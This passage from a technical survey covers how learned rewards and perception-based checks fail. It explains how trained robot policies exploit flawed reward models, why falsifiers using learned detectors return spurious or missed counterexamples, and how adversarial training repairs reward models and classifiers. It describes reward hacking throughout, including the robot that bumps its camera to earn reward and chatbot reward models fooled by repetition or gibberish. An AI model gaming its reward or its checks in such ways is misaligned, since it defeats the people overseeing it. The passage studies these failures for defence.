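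The feeding robot shows how such a reward can pass its tests. Let d be the distance of the spoon in front of the mouth, so that a negative d means the spoon is behind it. The true reward falls as |d| increases. Nearly all the recorded behavior approached the mouth from the front, where d and |d| are equal, so a reward that falls as d increases ranks almost every recorded pair correctly. This reward is −30 when the spoon is 30 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth, and +20 when the spoon is 20 cm behind it. The trained robot moved the spoon toward the head and even behind it.

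In the reaching task, the arm folded itself up and spun very fast. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below an arm that reached the target, but it had also learned to reward the speed of one joint. The true reward does not depend on that speed, though the two were weakly correlated in the recorded behavior. The policy could raise the speed far beyond anything in the recordings.

Removing joint angles, joint speeds and similar inputs from the reward model greatly improved the robot's performance but raised accuracy on held-out comparisons only slightly. Across their experiments, Tien and colleagues found that this accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the final policy performed. Some reward models with over 99% accuracy produced policies that failed, and higher accuracy sometimes came with worse behavior. The labels came from a formula, and noisy human labels would probably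 worsen the results, since added noise did so in their tests.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so an engineer can ask it whether a video shows a robot completing a task, without goal images or comparisons. These models have become a popular source of rewards. *MARVL* (2026) describes an older variant that uses CLIP to measure how well the current camera image matches a written goal and adds a multiple of that score to the task's own reward. However, *MARVL* found that the scores of such models tracked the robot's progress poorly during a perfect run of a button-pressing task.

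Even models built for robots misjudge ordinary recordings. *RoboReward* (2026) examined Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data and designed partly to estimate progress. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel without placing it there, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that pulled a drawer open as asked. Such errors also occurred on runs collected during reinforcement learning.

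Fine-tuning reward models on large sets of robot demonstrations makes their scores more accurate, but according to *Beyond Pixels* (2026), the fine-tuned models rely too much on appearance and fail on scenes that have the same meaning but look different.

*VLAW* (2026) judges robot runs with a small vision-language model that sees 16 frames of each run. The model's yes-or-no answers were too optimistic, so the researchers counted a run as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false accepts on 40 hand-labeled runs, but the sample is so small that the true share of false accepts could have been as high as 7% even if the sample had contained none. The stricter threshold is most convincing when engineers use the judge to sort existing runs, because sorting is a mild form of search. Training a policy directly on the judge's score would favor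 failures that still score above 0.8.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a nut in place, with an unmodified vision-language model as the only source of reward. Over five runs with different random seeds, the predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often reported success too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut. Rewarding the policy at that point removes its incentive to finish the task.

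They tried to fix the judge's instructions without retraining the judge. From 3 to 20 demonstrations, they cut many shorter clips, each ending at a different moment, so they knew which clips ended in success. A second model proposed new wordings for the instruction, and the search kept a wording if it scored better on

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted.

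The second term has a tiny weight because Gumbsch and colleagues worried much more about false accepts than false rejects. Perfect instructions score 1.01. Instructions that make the judge reject everything score 1.00, while instructions that make it accept every finished clip and 2% of the unfinished ones score 0.99. The search therefore tends to get stuck at "reject everything", and a robot learns nothing from a reward that is always 0. Gumbsch and colleagues handle this by repeating the search from different starting points, with different models proposing the wordings, and keeping the best result.

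The improved instructions reportedly led to better policies than other vision-language rewards across several simulated tasks, and let a real robot learn to put a lid on a pot. This is encouraging, since only the wording of a question changed. But the instructions stay fixed once policy training begins, like the reward model in the Pong experiment. The unfinished clips all come from the early stages of good demonstrations, so they help prevent premature judgments of success, but they contain none of the odd behavior that a policy might discover later.

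### Errors of the predicate and gaps in the observation

Some of these failures were plainly visible in the images the model received, and others weren't. This difference determines what could fix them. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to give a careful person exactly the model's input and ask whether the robot succeeded.

| Failure | What a careful person would conclude from the same input | What helps |
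|---|---|---|
| The arm moves oddly and the object is off the marker | The robot failed | Labeling such images as failures |
| The monkey is above the towel | The robot failed | A better judge or better instructions |
| The gripper is out of view after dropping the object | There is no sign of success | Giving no reward without evidence |
| The gripper is in front of the object | The robot succeeded | More information in the image |

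In the first two cases, the predicate misread evidence that was in the image. In the last case, the image lacked the evidence needed to distinguish success from the trick. Both produce the same image, so every function of the image must give them the same output.

The dropped object comes from Xu and Denil's lifting experiment. In their stacking task, a policy similarly blocked the camera's view of all the objects, and the plain reward model still gave a high reward. The camera images lacked information in both cases, but a reward model also makes an error when it accepts an image that shows no sign of success. The positive-unlabeled guard detected both tricks because the images looked unlike the labeled ones. Xu and Denil had also given the policies the exact positions of objects in the simulator, while the reward models received only images, so the policies could distinguish situations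 that the reward models could not.

Information missing from an observation may do no harm for years and then start to matter when somebody trains a policy. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 recorded images in which a gripper seems to hold a cup, and it really does in 998 of them. Accepting these images is right 99.8% of the time, and no predicate that uses only the image could do better. A robot trained on the predicate then learns to hover its gripper in front of the cup, and 950 of the next 1,000 such images come from hovering. Accepting them is now wrong 95% of the time. The predicate and the image are the same as before, but the policy has changed how often such an image shows a real grasp.

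Now suppose the warehouse robot bumps the camera, leaving it pointed at the neighboring aisle, which is empty. The model gives the sharp photograph of an empty aisle a high score, and everybody who looks at the photograph agrees, but a worker is crouching in the robot's own walkway. If bumping the camera brings the robot its reward sooner, training will reinforce the bumping.

The robot's reward is wrong even though the classifier is right about every image it receives. This counts as a false accept because the intent concerns the walkway and the situation x includes the camera. Tests on labeled photographs will not reveal the error, since the photographs match their labels.

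If the two aisles look alike, the remedies for predicate errors fail, because the picture is the same as a goal image. VICE gives the trick at least 0.5, as it does a real success. A person who answers the robot's questions will label the picture "clear". The members of an ensemble will agree, the positive-unlabeled guard will classify the picture as familiar, and the picture will pass a threshold of 0.99. A safety filter that stops the robot whenever a learned classifier predicts a collision fails in the same way if it uses the same camera.

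Information from another source helps. The warehouse could paint an aisle number on the floor within the camera's view, as the white lines helped people judge depth, and count any image without the right number as "not clear". It could also add a second camera or put the first one out of the robot's reach. Each of these blocks one exploit, but a policy may find another. For example, the robot might push a tall crate to where it hides the worker but not the number.

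The warehouse can also label runs by inspecting the walkway instead of the image. Staff would check the walkway after each run in a random sample of those the model passed. If they check 60 such runs and find the walkway clear every time, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the passed runs are false accepts, whatever the cause. This bound applies only to the policy they checked, so they would have to repeat the inspection after further training.

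## Spurious counterexamples from falsifiers that use learned perception

Before a warehouse lets a robot drive among people, its engineers can use a falsifier to search in simulation for situations where the robot does something dangerous. If the falsifier relies on a learned predicate, some of the counterexamples it finds may be spurious. These are false rejects, in which the predicate reports a violation that never happened. An error in the predicate's detector can also be a real fault of the robot, depending on what the detector is used for.

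### A search for violations, step by step

Suppose the robot is a driverless forklift that must always stay more than 5 meters away from people. The engineers need a simulator and scenario parameters for the falsifier to vary, such as how fast a worker walks, when he steps out from behind a shelf, and how bright the lamps are. Each setting of the parameters gives one run.

They write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for statements about quantities that change over time:

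G[0,T] (d(t) > 5).

Here d(t) is the distance to the nearest person at time t, and G[0,T] means "always, from the start of the run to its end at T". STL also has operators for "eventually" and "until".

A formula is either true or false for a run, which tells a search nothing about whether it is getting closer to a violation. STL therefore also assigns each run a robustness value, which has nothing to do with adversarial robustness. For the forklift it is

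ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 5).

If the forklift's closest distance during a run is 7 meters, ρ is 2. If its closest distance is 4.2 meters, ρ is −0.8, and the run violates the requirement by 0.8 meters.

The robustness value of a longer formula is computed from the values of its parts. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. One benchmark used in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) requires the gap between two cars to reach 15 at some moment in every 30-second window. Its robustness value is found by taking the largest gap in each window, then subtracting 15 from the smallest of these.

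An optimizer then tries to lower ρ. It picks parameters, runs the simulator, computes ρ and uses the result to pick the next parameters. If the worker steps out after 3 seconds, ρ might be 6, and after 4 seconds it might be 2, so the optimizer tries 4.5 seconds and gets −0.8. Random testing would have to find that timing by chance. The search stops when ρ falls below zero or the computing budget runs out. If the budget runs out first, the forklift could still be unsafe.

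### Reading the distance from a camera

A simulator knows where everybody is, so it can compute d(t) exactly. Engineers need a learned predicate when the requirement has no such formula, as with "the gripper holds the cup", or when the runs are recordings from a real warehouse. Suppose they replace the true distance with a detector's estimate from the camera image, and the detector mistakes a reflection for a person at one moment:

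| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance (meters) | 14 | 11 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Detector's estimate (meters) | 13.8 | 11.3 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 9.2 | −0.9 |

If e(t) is the detector's error, the optimizer now lowers ρ, the minimum of d(t) + e(t) − 5. It can bring the forklift closer to a person or find a scene in which the detector underestimates the distance, and the search ends up with whichever is easier to find. As the forklift controller gets better at keeping d(t) large, detector errors become the easier way to lower ρ.

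Because "always" takes the minimum over frames, a single bad frame can produce a spurious counterexample. Suppose the nearest person stays 7 meters away and the detector's errors are independent between frames and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters. The estimate then falls below 5 meters about once in 32,000 frames. A 200-frame run has a 0.6% chance of containing such a frame, but 1,000 runs have a 99.8% chance of containing at least one, even without an optimizer.

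Engineers can rule out these one-frame alarms by changing the formula to count a violation only if the estimate stays below 5 meters for half a second. This works less well for reflections, which change little between frames.

### Part of the robot or part of the check

The consequences of a detector error depend on whether the detector steers the forklift or supplies the distance in the formula.

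| Detector error | The detector steers, and the formula uses the true distance | The detector supplies the distance in the formula, and something else steers |
|---|---|---|
| It reports a person who isn't there | The forklift brakes for nothing, and the requirement holds | The falsifier reports a violation that did not happen |
| It misses a person who is there | The forklift may drive too close, which is a real violation | The forklift may drive too close and still pass the check |

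In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) simulated a car with automatic emergency braking. Radar measures the distance to obstacles within 30 meters, and beyond that a camera with an image classifier alerts the braking system. The formula requires the true distance to a stationary car ahead to stay above zero, so a violation is a collision. The search covered starting speeds up to 40 mph, starting distances up to 60 meters, and color pictures of 1000 by 600 pixels.

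There are far too many such pictures to search directly, so Dreossi and colleagues computed which starting speeds and distances avoid a collision if the classifier is always right, and which do so if it is always wrong. The starts that are safe with the perfect classifier but end in a crash with the always-wrong one form the "region of uncertainty". The classifier's errors can decide the outcome only in this region.

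To find classifier errors relevant to that region, they then generated pictures of a car on a desert highway, varying only its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. This restriction is a strong prior on the search, and the correct label is known because every picture contains a car. On 1,000 such pictures, one classifier, AlexNet, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road.

Finally, they ran the full simulation with the misclassified pictures:

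| Starting speed and distance | Picture | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | Car in the middle, missed | −24.60 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | Car in the middle, missed | −23.86 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | Car at the side, recognized | 9.09 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | Car in the middle, missed | −24.38 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | Car at the side, recognized | 12.41 |

Moving the car to the side of the road turned both crashes into safe stops, so the classifier's error caused the crashes. The large negative values presumably arise because the simulated car keeps going after it reaches the obstacle. Three other candidates, including one at 28 mph and 50 meters, were harmless, with values between 7.40 and 9.93. A second classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car about 5 meters away, but this made no difference because the system relies on radar at that range.

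These counterexamples are real faults of the simulated system, but the system is only a demonstration. Both classifiers were trained on general photographs from ImageNet, and the researchers matched pictures to starting distances by hand.

In another case study, the braking system relied on a network trained to detect cows, which reached 95% accuracy on validation images. Dreossi and colleagues found a cluster of pictures it got wrong, and most of the simulations that used them ended with the car hitting the cow. Accuracy alone isn't enough to estimate how often this would happen in ordinary driving. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) shows how to calculate the probability that a whole run satisfies a formula from a classifier's error rates. That probability is the right measure for ordinary driving, but error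 rates from a test set don't apply to pictures that a search has selected.

Seshia, Jha and Dreossi argue in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* that engineers should look for misclassifications that make the whole system fail, and that a model doesn't need to resist small pixel changes where doing so wouldn't prevent such a failure. However, whether an error counts as harmless depends on the formula being checked. A car that brakes for a nonexistent cow satisfies "never hit a cow" but might be hit from behind.

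### Where the term comes from

The term "spurious counterexample" is older than learned perception. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) used it for a problem in checking hardware and software. A program checks every possible behavior of a design, which is feasible only if the design has few enough states. For designs with too many states, engineers check an abstract model that merges many states into one.

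Suppose the warehouse has ten charging bays, all free, and the engineers want to prove that the second robot to arrive always finds one. Their abstract model records only whether there are "some" free bays or "none". When a robot takes a bay from "some", the model has to allow either "some" or "none" to be left, because it doesn't record how many there were. The check therefore returns a counterexample in which the first robot takes a bay, none are left and the second robot waits. In the real warehouse nine bays are left, so the counterexample is spurious.

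The remedy is to refine the model just enough to exclude the error. If the model distinguishes "none", "one" and "two or more", the first robot leaves at least one bay free and the proof succeeds. The method of Clarke and colleagues automates this refinement in a loop. It checks the abstract model, tests whether any counterexample can happen in the real system, and if not, uses the counterexample to decide which states to separate. The conference version, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), reports a test on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, which each store one bit.

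An abstraction of this kind allows everything the real system can do and some things it can't. A counterexample may therefore be spurious, but if the check finds none, the real system has none either. A learned detector can err in both directions, reporting people who aren't there and missing people who are, so a falsifier that relies on it can return spurious counterexamples and overlook real ones in the same search.

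### How many alarms are real

Suppose the engineers simulate 100,000 random runs, and the forklift comes too close to a person in 10 of them. The detector in the formula flags 95% of these violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other runs. On average, it flags 9.5 real violations and about 100 false ones (0.1% × 99,990), so only 8.7% of the flagged runs are real violations.

Catching every real violation would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 9.1%, because nearly all alarms come from runs without a violation. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 49%. A rate of 0.1% per run is already hard to achieve. If a run has 200 frames and a false detection in any of them triggers the alarm, the detector can make only about one such error in 200,000 frames.

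An optimizer changes these numbers because it no longer draws runs at random. The result depends on whether it increases the number of real violations or false alarms more:

| How the runs were chosen | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| Search makes both 50 times as common | 475 | 5,000 | 8.7% |
| Search makes real violations 100 times and false alarms 10 times as common | 950 | 1,000 | 49% |
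| Search makes real violations 10 times and false alarms 100 times as common | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

A falsifier that varies only how the worker walks may be closer to the third row, because it mostly searches for close encounters. If it can also vary lamps, reflections and textures, it has many more ways to cause detector errors, and the last row becomes more plausible. These multipliers are invented, and engineers would have to measure the real ones by checking a sample of the alarms from each search.

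Sorting the alarms by robustness value, lowest first, can put spurious ones ahead of real failures. A controller that brakes slightly late might bring the forklift to within 4.5 meters of a worker, for a value of −0.5, while a reflection that the detector places 1 meter ahead gives −4.

### Learned predicates inside the formula

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, measured the errors of learned predicates in a formula. An engineer supplies reference images, such as one of an empty gripper. A pretrained network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. The predicate holds if the embedding of the current camera image is within a threshold distance of a reference embedding.

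In one example, the formula requires the scene to keep looking like "not grasped", which means the embedding distance must stay below a threshold of 0.409. The distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the robustness value is about −0.02. The alarm is correct, because the robot has grasped the object by the last frame. But the value is based on the distance between embeddings and doesn't measure how firmly the gripper holds the object.

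Kapoor and colleagues compared such predicates with the true positions in a simulated navigation task. The predicate for reaching a goal was correct in 87% of the moments when it reported an arrival, and it detected 83% of real arrivals. They then set the threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses labeled runs to guarantee that a predicate detects a chosen share of true events. Detection rose to 93%, and the share of reports that were correct fell to 79%.

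Whether the looser threshold is safer, as they describe it, depends on the formula. For "never enter this area", a looser threshold gives more false alarms and fewer missed violations. For "eventually reach the goal", it passes more runs that never reached the goal.

The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the labeled ones. An optimizer breaks this assumption because it selects runs for their low values. Kapoor and colleagues monitored existing runs and did not search for new ones, so their error rates are a first estimate of a falsifier's and are probably too low.

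Their method also worked on recordings of real robots. Its average F1 score, which combines the two percentages above into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.813, compared with 0.390 for a small vision-language model, though the comparison covered only five tasks. In a simulated block-sorting task, the score was 0.593, so the predicate's quality varies a lot with the scene.

### Violations that the search avoids

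Suppose the forklift passes 2 meters from a worker in grey whom the detector misses. The next nearest person is 14 meters away, so the formula uses a distance of 14 and gives a robustness value of 9, although the true value is −3. The falsifier records the run as very safe and, because the value is high, moves its search away from this part of the scenario space. More computing time won't necessarily help, because the optimizer will spend most of it on other parts.

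In the 100,000 random runs, a detection rate of 95% implied that the detector would miss one real violation in twenty. This assumes that it misses people no more often in dangerous runs than in ordinary ones. The assumption fails if the same detector also steers the forklift, because missing the worker is then a likely reason for driving too close. If missed detections cause eight of the ten real violations, the detector in the formula misses the same worker in the same frames, so it reports none of those eight and an average of 1.9 of the other two. With 100 false alarms, fewer than 2% of the alarms are real, and the forklift's most serious fault produces no alarm.

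In a simulator, engineers can avoid this by using the true distance to guide the search wherever it exists. They can also search for disagreement by maximizing the difference between the detector's estimate and the true distance. That search finds workers the detector misses, whether or not the forklift hits them. Engineers can then run the full simulation to see which of these errors matter, as in the work of Dreossi and colleagues.

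### Sorting the alarms

The easiest way to check an alarm is to recompute the formula from the positions the simulator recorded. This would expose all 100 false alarms. Engineers should do it for every run, including those without an alarm, because the missed violations are in those runs. The check is possible only if the simulator records the relevant fact. A simulator may record the positions of the gripper and the cup but have no variable for "holds".

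Another check is to replay the run in a more faithful simulator, or on the warehouse floor with a dummy. An alarm caused by a crude rendering of a wet floor should disappear. But a real violation can also disappear if the replay shifts the worker's step by a tenth of a second, so it helps to replay a few nearby settings too.

People can also watch the flagged moments. At three minutes each, 110 alarms take about five and a half hours, which is feasible, but 10,000 take 500 hours. An optimizer tends to return many near-copies of the same scene, so engineers can group the alarms and have people judge a few from each group. People can't settle cases where the image lacks the evidence, as when the gripper hides the object.

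Nobody has the true positions for recordings from a real warehouse. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) lists checks that don't need them, including comparing redundant sources, using knowledge of the domain, and testing whether results are consistent over time. A detection of a person that lasts a tenth of a second in the middle of an empty aisle fails at least the last two.

How much a second detector helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose it has the same error rates and the engineers keep only the alarms on which both agree. If their errors are independent, about 9 real alarms and 0.1 false ones remain, so 99% are real. If the second detector shares half of the first one's false alarms, 50 false ones remain and only 15% are real. Separately trained networks often share errors, as the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues showed, so a different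 kind of sensor, such as radar, is a better choice than another network on the same camera. It is also better to keep the second detector out of the search, because if the optimizer has to satisfy both detectors, the search will favor scenes that fool both.

### Excluding a spurious point and searching again

Once engineers know that a counterexample is spurious, they can forbid it and continue the search. Kundu and colleagues automate this for a case in which the learned model stands in for the system under test instead of the specification. Their test systems include cars, an aircraft and an automatic transmission. They simulate many runs and train a neural network to predict the system's state from its starting state, its inputs and the elapsed time. The search then works on the network:

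1. An attack algorithm or a verification tool looks for a start and an input signal that lead the network to predict an unsafe state.
2. The falsifier replays them in the original simulator.
3. If the simulator also reaches an unsafe state, the search ends with a valid counterexample.
4. If it doesn't, the falsifier removes that point from the allowed inputs and searches again, for up to an hour in total.

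Kundu and colleagues tried this on 37 combinations of a system and a requirement. With a gradient-based attack called PGD, the network method found valid counterexamples for 14 of them. It could not be applied to another 13, because it handles only requirements of the form "never enter this unsafe region".

For each combination, Kundu and colleagues also report the most exclusions any run needed before it found a valid counterexample. With PGD, this was 0 for seven of the 14 combinations and between 1 and 5 for the others. With the verification tool Nnenum, the largest number was 9. These numbers are encouraging, but they are maxima over up to ten runs, so they don't show what share of the finds were spurious. They also leave out searches that timed out, some of which may have failed because they kept returning spurious points.

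Researchers who use falsifiers usually report how many counterexamples they found and how long it took, but rarely how many they rejected as spurious. Without that number, an engineer can't estimate how much work it will take to sort the real counterexamples from the spurious ones.

If engineers exclude only the single point a search returned, the next search can return a point right beside it. Excluding a neighborhood around each point helps only if the region of error is small. Suppose a scenario has four parameters, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the detector errs whenever the lamp brightness is above 0.8. The errors fill 20% of the space. A cube with sides of 0.1 covers 0.01% of it, so the engineers would have to exclude 2,000 cubes, and excluding any of them could also hide a real violation. They would do better to describe the whole region or to retrain the detector on the counterexamples.

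Kundu and colleagues' other method trains a decision tree to predict a run's robustness value from a series of yes-or-no conditions on the inputs. The conditions that lead to a negative prediction describe a region of inputs, such as "angle below 4.18". The method then runs the original simulator on random inputs from that region and counts only the violations that occur in those runs, so the simulator has confirmed every counterexample it returns. If it finds too few, it adds the new runs to the training data and builds a new tree. This method found valid counterexamples for 33 of the 37 combinations. Part of the difference between the two methods' results is due to the network method being unable to handle all the requirements, which this method can.

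### Generated pictures in place of a camera

Simulating a camera is slow, and a verifier can't analyze a rendering program the way it can a neural network. Some researchers therefore train a generative model to produce the picture a camera would see in a given state. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) did this for an aircraft that steers by camera while taxiing down a runway. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus a few random numbers that represent all other variation in the picture. The paper joins the generator to the control network, proves that the aircraft stays on the runway from many starting states, and notes that the same setup could be used to search for failures.

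The perception network is part of the controller here, so an error on a realistic picture is a real fault. The counterexample is spurious if the camera would never produce the picture.

One common assumption about generators does nothing to prevent this. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) considers it unrealistic to expect a generator g to match the camera h exactly. It assumes instead that

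sup over s, ω of ( inf over z of ‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ) ≤ ε.

The assumption is that for every state s and every real condition ω, such as the weather, some random input z makes the generator produce a picture within ε of the real one. The generator may also produce pictures that no camera would take. It resembles the abstraction of Clarke and colleagues, which includes every real behavior but may add others. If the assumption holds, the falsifier can come within ε of any real failure, but it can still return spurious ones.

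Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, searched for failures in this way. Their car has to stop before a stationary obstacle, using a network that estimates its distance to the obstacle from a 32 by 32 pixel picture. They divided the range of starting distances (up to 60 meters) and speeds (up to 30 meters per second) into 10,000 cells, then sampled starts and generated pictures in each. They found a failing run in 3,464 cells with an older generator for grey pictures and in 3,498 with their own generator for color pictures.

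Akinwande and colleagues confirmed each failure by repeating the calculation with higher numerical precision. This rules out rounding errors, but unrealistic pictures could still cause the failures, because the repeated calculation uses the same generator. The generators' pictures do differ from the camera's. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the older generator scored 0.449 against held-out frames, and the new one scored 0.823. They acknowledge that nothing formally ties their generator to the camera.

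Most of these failures are nevertheless real within the benchmark, because no controller could have prevented them. At full braking the car decelerates at about 7.9 m/s², so it needs about 57 meters to stop from 30 m/s. By a rough calculation, some 3,300 of the 10,000 cells contain starts from which even immediate full braking is too late, which also explains why two generators of very different quality led to almost the same count. In the remaining 200 or so failing cells, the controller, the perception network or an unrealistic picture could be at fault. Spurious counterexamples would be a small share of the total, but they could be a large share of the cells that are informative about the controller.

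Those cells are easier to check with the newer generator because its extra inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting, with known ranges. An engineer can set up the same lighting in the original driving simulator, run the car from the same start, and see whether it still hits the obstacle. The older generator's random inputs have no physical meaning, so an engineer can't recreate the conditions of a failing run.

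## Repairing a predicate with the failures that search finds

Engineers can correctly label the inputs that a predicate misjudges, add them to the training data, retrain the predicate and search again. Robotics researchers do a version of this when they train a success classifier on states that a policy has visited. Repeating this process usually makes failures harder to find, and several groups have measured by how much. It is less clear whether failures also become harder to find with a larger or different kind of search.

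### Adversarial training

Researchers have studied the loop most thoroughly for small changes to images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as one optimization problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

θ stands for the model's weights, x is a training image with correct label y, L is the loss, and E is the average over images. S is the set of changes an attacker may make, such as all changes that alter no pixel by more than ε.

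The inner step, the maximum, is an attack that searches for the allowed change to each training image that raises the loss most. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, and after each move brings the image back into the allowed set. The outer step is ordinary training on the attacked images with their original labels. The two steps alternate, so the attack always targets the current weights.

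Suppose a linear camera model computes a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, where each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and a faint floor texture adds 1 to the score of a typical clear walkway. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.03 can shift the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3, which more than cancels the 1 from the texture. Adversarial training therefore teaches the model to ignore the texture, even though using it helped on ordinary images.

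The inner step depends on how well its attack finds high-loss inputs. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the losses it reached for any one image were similar. They conjecture that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone, but they acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss may exist.

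Their best network for CIFAR-10 kept 46% accuracy under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Its most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 75.28% of photographs right when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255, and 93.6% without an attack, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists an ImageNet network with 62.3% accuracy under attacks of up to 4/255 and 79.7% without an attack. The best ordinary ImageNet model in *VanillaBench* gets 91.0%. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. Robust ImageNet models averaged 8.5 points below ordinary models of the same design.

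### Failures from a renderer

A renderer lets engineers search far beyond small pixel changes, because it records what it drew and can label every picture it makes. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, used one to repair squeezeDet, a network that finds cars in road pictures. Their renderer placed one to three cars on a road background and varied the cars' positions and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and color. Fourteen numbers described each picture.

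Dreossi and colleagues trained the detector on 1,500 random pictures. On 750 others, its precision (the share of its detections that were real cars) was 98.5%, and it found 98.4% of the cars. They then drew more random pictures and collected those on which precision or the share of cars found fell below 75%. They added half of these failures to the training set, kept the other half for testing, retrained the detector and repeated the process. The table gives precision on each set of pictures for the best version of the detector from each round.

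| Detector | Original test pictures | Failures of the original | Failures after round 1 | Failures after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 69.6% | – | – |
| After round 1 | 98.8% | 82.0% | 59.2% | – |
| After round 2 | 99.0% | 86.5% | 82.2% | 53.1% |
| After round 3 | 99.7% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 87.9% |

Each repair worked on held-out failures of the kind it targeted and did no harm on the original test pictures, but each repaired detector had failures of its own. After round 3, precision on the two older sets fell by one to three points, although the training data still included failures from the earlier rounds. That drop is small enough to be due to chance.

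Dreossi and colleagues took about 6 hours to collect failures in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. They call this growing effort an informal measure of increasing assurance. But they drew pictures at random in this experiment, so the hours mostly measure how rare failures had become among random pictures. In a separate test on the original detector, random sampling found 103 failures in 10,000 tries, while a search guided by what earlier failures had in common found 329.

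*VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit that automates the loop of searching for failures and retraining on them, can search by random sampling, which gives varied failures, or by optimization, which quickly finds failures that resemble one another. Varied failures are probably better for retraining, since the method that spread its samples most evenly gave the best results overall in Dreossi and colleagues' comparison.

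### Adversarially trained reward models

Nobody can render a chatbot's answer from known parameters, so the label has to come from elsewhere. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, take it from a second reward model. They train a language model to attack the first reward model, R₁, by giving it the reward

R₁(y) − λ · R₂(y)

for any answer y that R₁ scores above the average ordinary answer. Answers below that bar always earn less. R₂ is the second reward model, and λ was between 8 and 12.

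The attacker's reward is R₁ − λR₂. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 on R₁ and −2 on R₂ gets a reward of 21, while an answer that scores 3 on both gets −27. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that score well on R₁ and poorly on R₂. Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with an ordinary answer, labeled the ordinary one as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data without having anyone check them. After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked.

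They also attacked three leading reward models and had people judge 50 pairs for each. People agreed that the attack had produced the worse answer in 100% of pairs for one model, 83% for another and 79% for the third. One model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to text without punctuation. Ordinary over-optimization, with three times the best number of training steps, succeeded in only 18 to 24% of pairs.

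Chatbots trained on the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on conventional ones. Their peak quality was only slightly higher in the experiment with a gold model, so the main gain was that quality declined later. The procedure took about three times as much computing as standard training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final chatbot worse, possibly because the attacks were so similar.

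*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from combining several kinds of adversarial training. A language model judge preferred the resulting chatbots, which also drifted less from their starting point. The judge is itself a learned predicate, so human ratings would be stronger evidence.

Other methods change the source of the attacks or the part of the system that gets repaired. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator corrupts correct reasoning steps, and the reward model learns to spot the errors. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model frozen and train a separate auditor to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activations. *HARVE* (2026) removes the part of the final scoring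 layer that responds to known exploits, but still found severe failures on particular kinds of exploit across eight reward models.

### A filter for injurious text

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, relied on people for both the attacks and the labels. Their system added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and a classifier blocked sentences that introduced an injury to any character. A false accept is a sentence with such an injury that the classifier lets through.

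They retrained the classifier after each of three kinds of attack:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand, looking for injurious text that the classifier scored as safe.
- GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased such examples into 12,514 more.
- Contractors wrote 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the injury score.

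Contractors using the tool took 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes to find one in the final classifier. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes.

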